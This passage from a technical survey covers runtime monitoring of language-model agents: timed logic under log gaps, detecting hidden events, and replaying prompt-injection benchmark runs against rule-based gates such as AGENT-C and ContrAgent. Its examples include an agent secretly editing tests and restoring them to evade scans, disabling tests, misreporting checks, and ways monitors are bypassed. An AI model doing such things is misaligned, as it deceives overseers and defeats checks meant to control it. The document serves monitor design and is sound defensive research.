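In Cimatti and colleagues' notation, an observation is a sequence of triples, each with a condition, a time interval and a number of events. For example, (pass, [30,32], = 1) means that exactly one pass occurred between minutes 30 and 32. The gap between minutes 22 and 28 is (true, [22,28], ≥ 0), which allows any number of events of any kind. If sequence numbers show that five entries are missing, the last part becomes "= 5". The triples follow the order of the events even when their intervals overlap, so a log can record that an approval came before a restart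 without giving the exact time of either.

The paper's main example reuses the property with an *a* within the first 10 time units and no *b* in the first 20. One could read *a* as the start of a test run, which locks the files for 10 minutes, and *b* as an edit made through a tool that logs nothing. The monitor never observes *b*, but it may assume that no *b* occurs within 10 time units after an *a*. It observes an *a* at time 0, another between 6 and 7, and a third between 15 and 16:

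| Observed *a* | Rules out *b* until at least |
|---|---|
| At 0 | 10 |
| Between 6 and 7 | 16 |
| Between 15 and 16 | 25 |

These periods rule out a *b* before time 20, so the monitor returns "satisfied" at time 16. Without the assumption, it would return "undetermined" forever.

If *b* were observable and occurred at time 22, the verdict would change to "out of model". The property would still be true, since it only covers the first 20 time units, but the monitor would have reached the right answer from a false assumption.

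The method cannot check the 19-minute budget directly, because a timed automaton's clocks cannot pause. It can show that the tests were still running at minute 24.9, and the user can then add the missing minutes of work to the recorded total.

### Computing the four verdicts

The algorithm extends the zone method to three automata: the assumption, the assumption combined with the property, and the assumption combined with the property's negation. Before the run, the monitor again computes each automaton's live states.

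After each observation, the monitor computes every state that each automaton could have reached. It lets time pass within the stated interval and takes every transition that fits the condition. If the number of events is unlimited, it repeats this step until no new states appear. It then makes up to three checks:

1. If the assumption automaton has no live state left, the verdict is "out of model".
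2. If the combination with the negated property has none, the verdict is "satisfied".
3. If the combination with the property has none, the verdict is "violated".

Otherwise the verdict is "undetermined".

For the test run, the assumption automaton needs a location called Testing and a clock that starts at 0 when the run begins. The only transition out of Testing requires the clock to be at least 4. During the gap, Testing is therefore the only possible location until minute 25. After that, the agent may still be testing or may have moved on to anything else the model permits.

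The set of possible states can grow exponentially with the number of observations, so only experiments can show whether the method is fast enough.

### Three simulated systems

Cimatti and colleagues implemented the algorithm on top of UPPAAL, a tool for analysing timed automata. In their first experiment, a system produces ten events in a row, with 50 to 100 time units between each event and the next. The tenth must occur within 675 time units of the first. After the seventh event, the remaining three steps take between 150 and 300 units. The monitor can therefore confirm the deadline at once if the seventh event came by time 375, and report a miss if it came after 525. Over 1,000 random runs, the assumption had a large effect:

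| Verdict reached | Without the assumption | With the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tenth event | 33 runs | 522 runs |
| At the tenth event | 457 runs | 478 runs |
| Still undetermined afterwards | 510 runs | 0 runs |

The 510 undetermined runs met the deadline, but the rule applies to every occurrence of the first event. Without the assumption, the sequence might start again and miss the deadline next time.

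Hidden events slow the monitor because the set of possible states grows until the next visible event. In a run of 100 events, 40 of them hidden, the monitor took 25 microseconds per event on average and 116 at most. With 5,000 hidden events in a row, the maximum rose to 32 milliseconds.

The second system is a conveyor belt with a fault that the monitor cannot observe. Processing an item normally takes 8 to 10 time units, but once the fault occurs it takes 7 to 9. The monitor receives only the start, stop and move signals, and can place each one only within an interval two time units long.

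Suppose the first item starts at time 1 and stops between 8 and 10, and the second starts between 10 and 12 and stops between 16 and 18. Either item could be normal on its own, though the second only if it took exactly 8 units. But if both were normal, the first would have stopped at 9 or later, so the second could not have started before 11 or stopped before 19. It stopped by 18, so the fault must have occurred. In 93 of 1,000 simulated runs with the fault, the monitor detected it after only two signals. The slowest detection took 77 signals.

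In the third system, several jobs share two resources, and the monitor observes when each job finishes but not which resource it used. The assumption automaton must cover every combination of the jobs' states. As the number of jobs rose from two to nine, the automaton grew from 14 to 14,336 locations, and the slowest response time rose from 0.1 milliseconds to 1.3 seconds. A model of an agent with many parallel subagents would grow in the same way.

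The simulated runs in all three experiments satisfied the assumption, so the results show only how much a true assumption helps. The experiments did not test how often a false assumption would lead to wrong verdicts, or how soon an "out of model" verdict would reveal that the assumption was false.

### What a monitor can know about a hidden event

Before a run, a user may want to know whether the logs are good enough to reveal a certain kind of hidden event at all. Bollig treats this as a question about knowledge. An observer *knows* a statement if it is true in every run of the model that looks the same to the observer so far. A system is diagnosable for a hidden event e within D time units if it satisfies

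□(e → ◇[0,D] K P e)

where K means "the observer knows that" and P means "at some time up to now". Whenever e occurs, the observer must know within D time units that it has occurred.

He illustrates the untimed version with four small systems. In each, the observer sees a normal signal at every step until a hidden error occurs:

| What the observer sees from the error onwards | When the observer knows of the error |
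|---|---|
| Two more normal signals, then a different signal forever | Within two steps |
| Normal signals, as before | Never |
| No signal at the step of the error, then normal signals | At once |
| Normal signals for any length of time, then a different signal forever | Eventually, but with no limit on the delay |

In the repair job, the hidden event could be the agent editing the tests through an unlogged tool. Suppose a scanner compares the test files with the originals every five minutes. If the agent cannot undo an edit, the observer learns of it within five minutes. If the agent can restore the original file before the next scan, a run with an edit can look exactly like a run without one, so no delay D is long enough to guarantee detection.

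A program can search for such pairs of runs. It simulates two copies of the model that must produce the same observations, and starts a clock when the hidden event occurs in the first copy. If the second copy can avoid the event until the clock passes D, the system is not diagnosable within D. For timed automata, this question is decidable, but the opposite question, whether an observer can never learn that the event occurred, is undecidable. A user can therefore check whether a set of logs always reveals an edit in time, but no algorithm can determine in general whether an agent could keep every edit secret.

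With several observers, there may always be one who can tell that an event occurred, even if none can tell that it did not. Suppose each hidden edit triggers an alert in either the agent's log or the server's log, but never in both, and each log has a different reader. Whoever reads the log with the alert knows of the edit. If there is no alert, neither reader can rule out an edit, because the alert might be in the other log. A single monitor that reads both logs can rule out an edit when it finds no alert in either.

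### Estimating what happened in the gap

If the assumptions leave a verdict undetermined, a user can still estimate which answer is more likely. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) uses a hidden Markov model to fill the gaps left when a monitor samples only some of a program's events to save computing time. Such a model has hidden states, probabilities of moving between them, and probabilities of what each state produces in the log.

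The standard forward algorithm stores a probability for every hidden state. At each step it updates these using the transition probabilities, then gives more weight to the states most likely to have produced the observed entry. During a gap there is no entry, so it applies only the transition probabilities. Stoller and colleagues extend this algorithm to estimate the probability that a run satisfies a temporal property.

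For the repair job, suppose the user does not know how long test runs take. Past runs suggest that an agent working in one minute is still working in the next with probability 0.9, and that an idle agent resumes work in the next minute with probability 0.5. The log shows the agent working in the minutes just before and after the gap.

The probability that the agent works through all six missing minutes and the minute after them is 0.9⁷, or 0.478. Adding up every pattern of work and idleness in the gap, the probability that it is working in the minute after is 0.834. Since the log shows that it was, the probability that it worked throughout the gap is 0.478 / 0.834, or 57%. The same calculation gives the other totals:

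| Work in the gap | Total working time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 minutes | 17 to 19 minutes | 3.5% |
| 3 to 5 minutes | 20 to 22 minutes | 39.2% |
| 6 minutes | 23 minutes | 57.4% |

The probability that the agent broke the 19-minute budget is therefore about 96.5%. This is not a sound verdict, because even if the model is correct, about 35 out of 1,000 agents with the same record would have kept to the budget. The estimate also depends on the probabilities chosen. If idle agents resumed with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, the chance that the agent kept to the budget would rise to 6%.

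The cause of a gap also affects whether probabilities learned from ordinary minutes apply to it. Kalajdzic (2013) describes monitoring software that turns itself on and off to limit its use of computing time, and gaps of that kind may have little to do with what the program is doing. But if a crash stopped both the logging software and the agent, the agent was idle throughout the gap, and those probabilities do not apply.

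Another approach tracks the possibilities without estimating how likely they are. *Approximate Stream Reasoning with Metric Temporal Logic under Uncertainty* (de Leng and Heintz, 2019) extends the method of rewriting a formula after each event to cases where the true state is uncertain. Its procedure tracks every hypothesis consistent with the observations, and the user can trade precision for speed.

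The rule against editing the tests is ¬edit-tests U[0,40] pass. Its remainder at the end of the gap is "true" if the tests passed during the gap before any edit, "false" if an edit came first, and ¬edit-tests U[0,12] pass if neither occurred. A monitor needs to store only these three remainders, no matter how many ways the gap could be filled. The recorded pass at minute 31 turns the third remainder into "true". The verdict is still undetermined because both "true" and "false" remain possible.

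Tiger and Heintz (2016) bring probabilities into the logic itself with P-MTL, an extension of MTL for reasoning about probabilistic and predicted states.

A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle, 2026) uses separate numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If r observations support a statement and s contradict it, these numbers are r, s and W, each divided by r + s + W, where W is usually 2. Suppose a user recovers the missing records from eight similar gaps and finds that the agent worked for more than two minutes in six of them. The belief is then 0.6, the disbelief 0.2 and the uncertainty 0.2. With 60 out of 80, the proportion is the same but the uncertainty falls to about 0.02. The logic has no time limits, and the user still has to choose the thresholds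 at which a belief becomes a verdict.

### Can anyone model a language-model agent?

The main objection to assumption models is that nobody has a reliable model of how a language-model agent behaves. If a user writes an automaton that predicts the agent's next step, the agent may soon deviate from the prediction, and a verdict that relied on the automaton could be wrong.

However, an assumption model does not need to predict the agent. It only needs to include everything the agent might do. The language model can be a single location in the automaton from which any permitted call may start at any time. The useful restrictions then come from the software around it:

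| Fact about the tools | What it rules out in a gap |
|---|---|
| A full test run takes at least four minutes | A run that starts at 21 and ends before 25 |
| The software cancels every call after ten minutes | A call that lasts longer |
| The agent's account has no permission to delete files | A deletion by that account |

An agent's permissions can help fill in a gap in the trace. If they did not allow it to delete files during the gap, and it had no other way to do so, then it did not violate the rule □¬delete in that period, whatever else happened.

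*Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems* (Waga, André and Hasuo, 2021) uses a loose model of this kind, called a bounding model. In its example, two vehicles drive close together and report their positions every 10 seconds. Given the limits on their speeds, the vehicles cannot have touched in the first 10 seconds, but they could have in the next 10. If the model includes everything the vehicles could do and the monitor raises no alert, the vehicles were safe. An alert may be false, because the model can also include movements that the real vehicles would never make.

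A loose model is less of a problem in monitoring than in model checking, where errors accumulate over time. Each new observation the monitor receives removes the uncertainty that built up since the last one. A loose model of an agent leaves more verdicts undetermined but does not make the final ones wrong.

Waga and colleagues' models are also more expressive than timed automata, because their variables can change at different rates. A variable that increases only while the agent works could, in principle, represent the agent's working time. This expressiveness makes the monitoring problem undecidable, so their algorithms may not terminate, although any answer they return is correct.

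These replies work best for limits that software enforces outside the agent's control. Cimatti and colleagues suggest that a user can also derive assumptions from data collected while the system runs. Such assumptions are weaker, because even if the shortest of 500 recorded test runs took four minutes, the next one could take three.

### When a false assumption goes unnoticed

"Out of model" exposes some false assumptions. Suppose that the agent disables the slow tests before it starts the suite, so that the run takes only 90 seconds and ends at minute 22.5. If the log recorded that end, no trace would fit both the log and the four-minute minimum, and the monitor would return "out of model". (It would not identify the cause, which could equally be a wrong timestamp.)

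But in the gap variant, the end of the run falls inside the gap. Suppose the agent then sits idle until minute 28 and works until 31, as before. It has worked for 12, 2.5 and 3 minutes, a total of 17.5, which is within the 19-minute budget. The monitor still calculates that it worked for at least 20 minutes and reports a violation. Every recorded entry fits the model, so the monitor never returns "out of model", and more entries from after the gap may not reveal the mistake.

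The assumption failed because it was about something the agent could change. The user could instead take the end of the test run from the test server's own log. If there is no such record, the monitor can compute the verdict both with and without the assumption. In this case it would report "undetermined" from the log alone and "violated if the test run took at least four minutes" with the assumption, so the user would know what to check before blaming the agent.

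## What agent logs record and what monitors have found in them

An assumption model can narrow a gap only if the log contains trustworthy events around it. Kekatos and colleagues, who found no real timestamps in three published collections of agent runs, also tested how much a monitor can detect in those records. Without running any agents themselves, they converted the recorded runs into event sequences and checked them with MonPoly, the window-based monitor for MFOTL.

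### Replaying recorded attacks

| Collection | Contents |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo | About 36,700 runs, most of them with an attacker's instructions planted in text that the agent reads, such as an email |
| STAC | 483 chains of calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step |
| R-Judge | 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 labelled unsafe and 270 safe |

The main AgentDojo results come from runs of one model, GPT-4o. An attacker tried to influence 6,680 of these runs and succeeded in 1,931. Only 123 runs contained no attack.

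Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules. Each requires an approval before a certain type of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The rule for destructive actions is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → (true S approved(a)))

where "true S" means "at some time up to now". A program sorts the calls into types by looking for keywords in the tools' names. In one STAC chain, for example, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named "confirm for deletion" and then deletes the entry. The program counts the third call as an approval, so the rule holds. But the agent made that call itself, so the verdict does not establish that any person agreed to the deletion.

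| Runs | At least one rule broken | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

Every STAC chain is an attack, so the STAC figure has no corresponding false-alarm rate. AgentDojo has few benign runs, so its false-alarm rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 38%. Two other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly. This is good evidence that the software evaluated the rules correctly, but it does not show whether the rules flag the right runs.

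Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these results. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so every risky action breaks a rule, and a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because the user had asked the agent to make payments.

In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, which Kekatos and colleagues present as an early warning. Some of these warnings may have been coincidental, because the rules also fire on the legitimate part of a task. For example, an email that the user wanted the agent to send could trigger an alarm shortly before the attack took effect.

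The keywords also caused errors. The list of approval words originally included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack", so the program treated 595 calls to tools for the Slack messaging service as approvals. Each of these calls suppressed every later alarm in its run. Kekatos and colleagues corrected this error and a similar one, which raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. With other reasonable ways of sorting the tools, detection ranged from 69% to 80% and false alarms from 26% to 44%.

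### What a rule gains from data

A more precise rule uses the names in the log. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues allowed a transfer if the payee had already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account's records:

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → (true S known(p)))

The same payment is now acceptable or not depending on what came before it, which no check of a single call can decide.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
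|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Office work: any message without approval | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Office work: message to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

Across all the models in AgentDojo, the payee rule removed 75 of the broader rule's false alarms in 700 benign banking runs and added none. The paper reports this as highly significant, but the payee rule could not have added any, because it fires only where the broader rule does. It is more useful to compare the false alarms removed with the detections lost. In GPT-4o's banking runs, the payee rule removed nearly half of the false alarms and lost about one in nine detections.

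An adversary may be able to write to the history that a monitor relies on, so a rule about past events is only as reliable as the record of those events.

### Why the approvals are missing

A user can approve an agent's proposal only if they can reply after the agent makes it. In AgentDojo, each run has a single user message, which states the task, and the agent then works alone to the end. An "approval" column added to the log would therefore always be empty.

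STAC runs average 2.6 user messages, but the user gives permission before the harmful step in only three of the 483 chains. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks whose rules require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing any data. These runs average about seven user messages, and in 52.5% of them the user grants permission before such a change.

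Only 88.7% of the τ-bench runs include a change, so the user's permission appears in about 59% of the runs that needed it. In the other 41%, the agent may have failed to ask, or the search may have missed the reply. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval, so the permission exists only as conversation text, and a monitor would need a separate program to recognise it. τ-bench also contains no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how much the approvals would improve detection.

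### Timed rules and a twelve-field record

With no timestamps in the three collections, Kekatos and colleagues could test timed rules only on logs that they wrote themselves:

| Rule | Obeyed | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Export data only with consent from the last 24 hours | Consent 12 hours earlier | Consent 48 hours earlier |
| Operate a device at most twice in six hours | Uses more than six hours apart | A third use within six hours |
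| Execute only with an authorisation from the last eight hours | Authorisation six hours earlier | Authorisation 40 hours earlier |

MonPoly gave the expected verdict in each case and on all 1,400 additional generated traces. The same people wrote the rules and the traces, so the results confirm that the time operators work as defined. They don't show how often real agents break such rules or whether a monitor would detect the violations.

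To make real tests possible, Kekatos and colleagues propose that logs record twelve fields for every event. Most of them would be useful in the repair job:

| Fields | Use in the repair job |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Checking the 40-minute deadline and the one-minute stop limit |
| Actor, tool, action | Distinguishing the user's stop order from the agent's own calls |
| Object, recipient | Identifying the file or task that a rule is about |
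| Source, trust domain | Distinguishing a pass recorded by the test server from one reported by the agent |
| Approval identifier, session identifier | Matching an approval to the request it answers |
| State before, state after | Detecting that a call changed the test files |

They argue that recording the fields adds little overhead because the surrounding software has all of them when the agent calls a tool. This is not quite right, because the software doesn't have the state after the call until the call ends.

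A log with all twelve fields filled in is enough to check the repair job's deadline, but not always its working-time budget. To calculate working time, a monitor needs entries for the start and end of each call and, when calls run in parallel, an identifier that links the two. The schema has no such identifier. It also has no sequence numbers, which a monitor needs to prove that no entry is missing, and it does not state how accurate the clock is.

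### When a record is enough for a rule

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives an exact test for whether a record is good enough. Let H be the set of histories that could occur, obs(τ) what the monitor receives from the history τ, and b(τ) the correct verdict. The record is sufficient if, for all τ and τ′ in H,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

A correct monitor exists exactly when any two histories that produce the same observations also have the same correct verdict. The monitor must give both histories the same answer, so if their correct verdicts differ, it is wrong about one of them. If the verdicts always match, each possible set of observations has only one correct verdict, and a monitor can return it.

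A log that records only the order of events fails this test for the repair job's deadline, because a run that passes the tests at minute 31 produces the same log as one that passes them at minute 41. Timestamps on the assignment and the pass make the log sufficient for the deadline. An assumption model can also help, because it removes histories from H and may leave no conflicting pair.

Ferrando built a system called AgenticRV that sends each monitor only the part of the record it needs. In one test, an agent had to get approval for an incident before sending a report about it. When the monitor could see which incident each event concerned, it blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. Without that information, it let through a report on one incident because the agent had approval for another. When the monitor received the reports but not the approvals, it blocked the two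 safe reports as well.

Filtering events can also change the meaning of a time limit. Ferrando's main example requires an approval within the last six *steps* before an agent repairs a system, where a step is an event that the monitor receives. If the approval came eight steps before the repair, it is too old. But if three of the steps since then were routine diagnostics, and someone filters these out to save processing time, the approval is only five steps old and the monitor accepts it, even though neither the formula nor the actual time elapsed has changed.

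Counting steps also means that an agent can use up its approval within seconds if it keeps making requests the monitor rejects, because each rejected request counts as a step. A limit in minutes avoids both problems, because removing or adding an entry doesn't change the times of the others.

### Attempts and effects

A blocked call is an action that the agent attempted but that never took effect. Suppose the rule is ¬edit-tests U[0,40] pass. The repair agent asks to edit the tests at minute 22, the software refuses, and the agent repairs the code properly by minute 31. The run satisfies the rule if *edit-tests* means that an edit took place, but violates it if *edit-tests* means that the agent requested one. A user checking whether the result is valid needs the first meaning, but one deciding whether to trust the agent with another job may care more about the second.

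A monitor that checks attempted calls and blocks whenever its verdict is "violated" can block far too much. That verdict is final, so a single refused request causes the monitor to block every later call, including harmless ones. This may be right for a task that the user wants to abandon after any violation. Otherwise, Ferrando recommends a *gate*, which checks only whether the current request is acceptable given what has actually happened. A separate audit monitor can record the refused attempts.

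Resetting the monitor after each refusal would not solve the problem, because it would then also forget approvals and stop orders.

### When blocking works

Ferrando proves that a gate keeps every completed action within a rule under four conditions:

- Every action passes through the gate.
- The gate decides on one action at a time, and each action takes effect before the next decision.
- The gate rejects every action that would break the rule.
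- If the gate rejects an action or fails to answer, the software really does stop the action.

The proof is by induction. Before the agent does anything, it has not broken the rule, and no action that the gate releases can break it.

Each condition can fail in practice. An agent with access to a tool outside the gate can act without being checked. Parallel calls can break the second condition. For example, if a rule allows three refunds and the agent has made two, a gate that checks two more requests at the same time may find each acceptable and release both.

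An agent can break a time limit without making a new request. At minute 29 of the repair job, the agent has used 21 of its 25 minutes of working time. If it then starts a call that can last up to ten minutes, the call may run past the limit after the gate has released it. The software has to cap the call at four minutes or cancel it when the working time runs out.

A monitor cannot enforce a deadline by blocking calls, since refusing calls does not make the tests pass, and blocking may even make matters worse. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that plans medical evacuation flights and is instructed to evacuate urgent casualties within the hour. The paper's formula requires that whenever a flight for an urgent casualty takes off, the report of the casualty is at most an hour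 old. An agent that never launches a flight satisfies this formula. A monitor that blocks every violation would refuse a launch at minute 61, even though a late flight is better than none. The monitor should instead warn someone before the hour is over, record a miss afterwards, and allow the late flight.

Blocking is better suited to the other rules that Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues test. In one scenario, the agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list to mention ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each step is acceptable on its own, but an aircraft with that marking must not carry ammunition. To stop the last step, a monitor has to combine the aircraft's position, the earlier marking and the text of the cargo list. The team tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if all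 the checks permit it. They report that this stopped every attack without false alarms, while using only one or two of the three kinds of check let a substantial share through. After a refusal, the agent still reached an acceptable outcome in four out of five episodes. The team designed the simulations itself, so the results don't establish how the method would perform elsewhere.

### Refusing a call and generating another

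A gate that only refuses calls may leave the agent unable to finish its task. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, which instead makes the language model produce a different call. Developers write rules such as "before looking up an order, the agent must have identified the customer who owns it". The rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and the current contents of a database.

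When the model proposes a call, AGENT-C adds it to the trace and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. The same satisfiability check lets a monitor report conflicts early. AGENT-C allows the call if the solver finds such a continuation, and discards it if the solver finds none or reaches no answer. With an open model, it can then go back to the point where the model chose the tool and generate a new call from there. If the model is available only through a company's servers, AGENT-C has to prompt it again from the start.

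AGENT-C lets an agent make other calls while a duty, such as closing a file it has opened, is unfulfilled, because the agent could still fulfil it later. When the agent tries to finish, AGENT-C checks for unfulfilled duties and ends the run in an error state if any remain. The formal guarantee covers only runs that end normally.

Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They compared it with AgentSpec, which checks hand-written rules, and DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each action against the policy in plain English. The results for Qwen3-32B, the largest open model they tested, were:

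| Guardrail | Retail: obeyed the rules | Retail: also completed the task | Airline: obeyed the rules | Airline: also completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |

The 100% figures are expected from a system that releases only calls its rules permit. The completion rates are more informative. AGENT-C's were more than double those of the unguarded model, although AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks. Some of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a task completed in violation of the rules as a failure.

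Stronger models gained less from AGENT-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate on the retail tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5%, and GPT-5's from 71.0% to 73.6%. But on 17 further retail tasks in which the user tried to get the agent to break the rules, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of cases without a guardrail and in none with AGENT-C. Kamath and colleagues did not test the other guardrails on these two models.

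The checks also take time. Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per ordinary task with AGENT-C and 333 without it, an increase of 44%. If the repair agent's 23 minutes of work grew by the same proportion, the agent would finish around minute 41 and miss its deadline.

### Contracts between an agent and its surroundings

Sometimes an agent fails because someone else did not do their part. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) addresses this by splitting each rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee by the agent. For the repair job, the assumption could be □(ask → ◇approve), that the user eventually approves every request, and the guarantee could be ◇pass, that the tests eventually pass. If the user never replies and the tests never pass, under the contract the fault lies with the surroundings. This resembles the "excused"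 outcome for stopped jobs and has the same weakness, since an agent could escape blame by asking a question that nobody is likely to answer.

Their system, ContrAgent, can check contracts before each call or on a recorded trace. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks in seven fields, some of which the written procedures permit and some of which they forbid:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
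|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% with procedures in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with contracts. This is the main practical argument for a separate monitor: its verdicts do not depend on how well the agent's model follows instructions. (Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.)

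On the recorded AgentDojo runs, ContrAgent reduced the success rate of attacks across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3% and raised false alarms on 0.8% of legitimate work. The general rules in the replay study produced far more false alarms on the same collection of runs. However, ContrAgent took the legitimate recipients for each task partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a monitor in ordinary use would not have. Of the attacks ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call.

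Another of their tests shows how much a count of violations can depend on a single rule. On a newer version of τ-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field, but it completed none of them four times without breaking a rule. Almost all of this gap came from a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When Xiao and colleagues ignored that rule, the share of tasks completed four times without a violation rose to between 19% and 59%. A user who sees only the violation total could mistake a breach of format for a serious failure.

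### Clock time or order

Most of these systems do not measure time:

| System | What its limits refer to |
|---|---|
| Replay study, rules on recorded runs | Order |
| Replay study, timed rules | Clock time, on logs written for the purpose |
| AgenticRV | Order, and numbers of steps |
| AGENT-C | Order |
| ContrAgent | Order, and numbers of calls or tokens |
| Simulated missions | Clock time, in simulation |

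ContrAgent's software can also read the time since an earlier event, but Xiao and colleagues leave clock time out of their formal model, so their definitions and proofs do not cover it. AgenticRV's events have timestamps, but its example formulas do not use them. None of the clock-time rules in the table is supported by evidence from recorded runs of real agents.

The timed rules also all depend on what happened before an action, unlike a deadline. A monitor can apply them when the agent proposes a call, either by checking that a consent, authorisation or report is recent enough or by counting recent uses of a device. A missed deadline involves no call, so a monitor that runs only when the agent makes one might never report it.

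None of these rules adds up working time either. ContrAgent's running count of tokens comes closest, and it can limit how many tokens an agent uses. But a long test uses no tokens while it runs, so a token limit is a poor substitute for the 25-minute budget.

### Harms that lie in content

An agent can meet every time limit and still cause harm through what it writes. Suppose the repair agent finishes at minute 31 and meets its deadline, budget and stop rule, but falsely reports that it has checked the program for security flaws. The objection to temporal monitoring is that many serious harms are of this kind, including leaked secrets, false information and dangerous advice.

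R-Judge seems to support the objection. The five general rules in the replay study flagged only 23.6% of its unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe records are harmful because of their content and leave no sign in the sequence of calls. But Xiao and colleagues report a far better result on the same 571 records. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records it found with the share of its alarms that were correct:

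| Method | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | 23.6% | 16.3% | 34% |
| Contracts based on R-Judge's list of risks | 87.0% | About 3% | 91.8% |
| Flagging every record | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The low figure therefore partly reflects the rules that Kekatos and colleagues chose. Contracts can search messages, arguments and results for text patterns, so a fixed rule can catch some harmful content if its author knows what to look for. Xiao and colleagues had R-Judge's list of risks to work from, and their contracts may do worse on harms outside it. Even with the list, the records they missed were again the ones in which the harm depended on meaning. The R-Judge results support a weaker form of the objection, that rules about calls also need a check on content.

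Ferrando combined a temporal monitor with a program that reads text, and tested them on an agent that repairs systems and sends out reports. The temporal monitor checked that approvals and backups were recent enough, and relied on a label for whether a report contained a secret. The other program read each report and its destination. In seven prepared scenarios, the agent made six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they blocked all six without blocking a safe one. In one scenario, the temporal monitor accepted a report that contained a secret because the label was wrong, and only the text-reading program caught it. That program searched for one fixed string and compared the destination with a short list of permitted addresses. Checking for false claims or bad advice would require a language model or a person, whose mistakes would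 affect the verdict.
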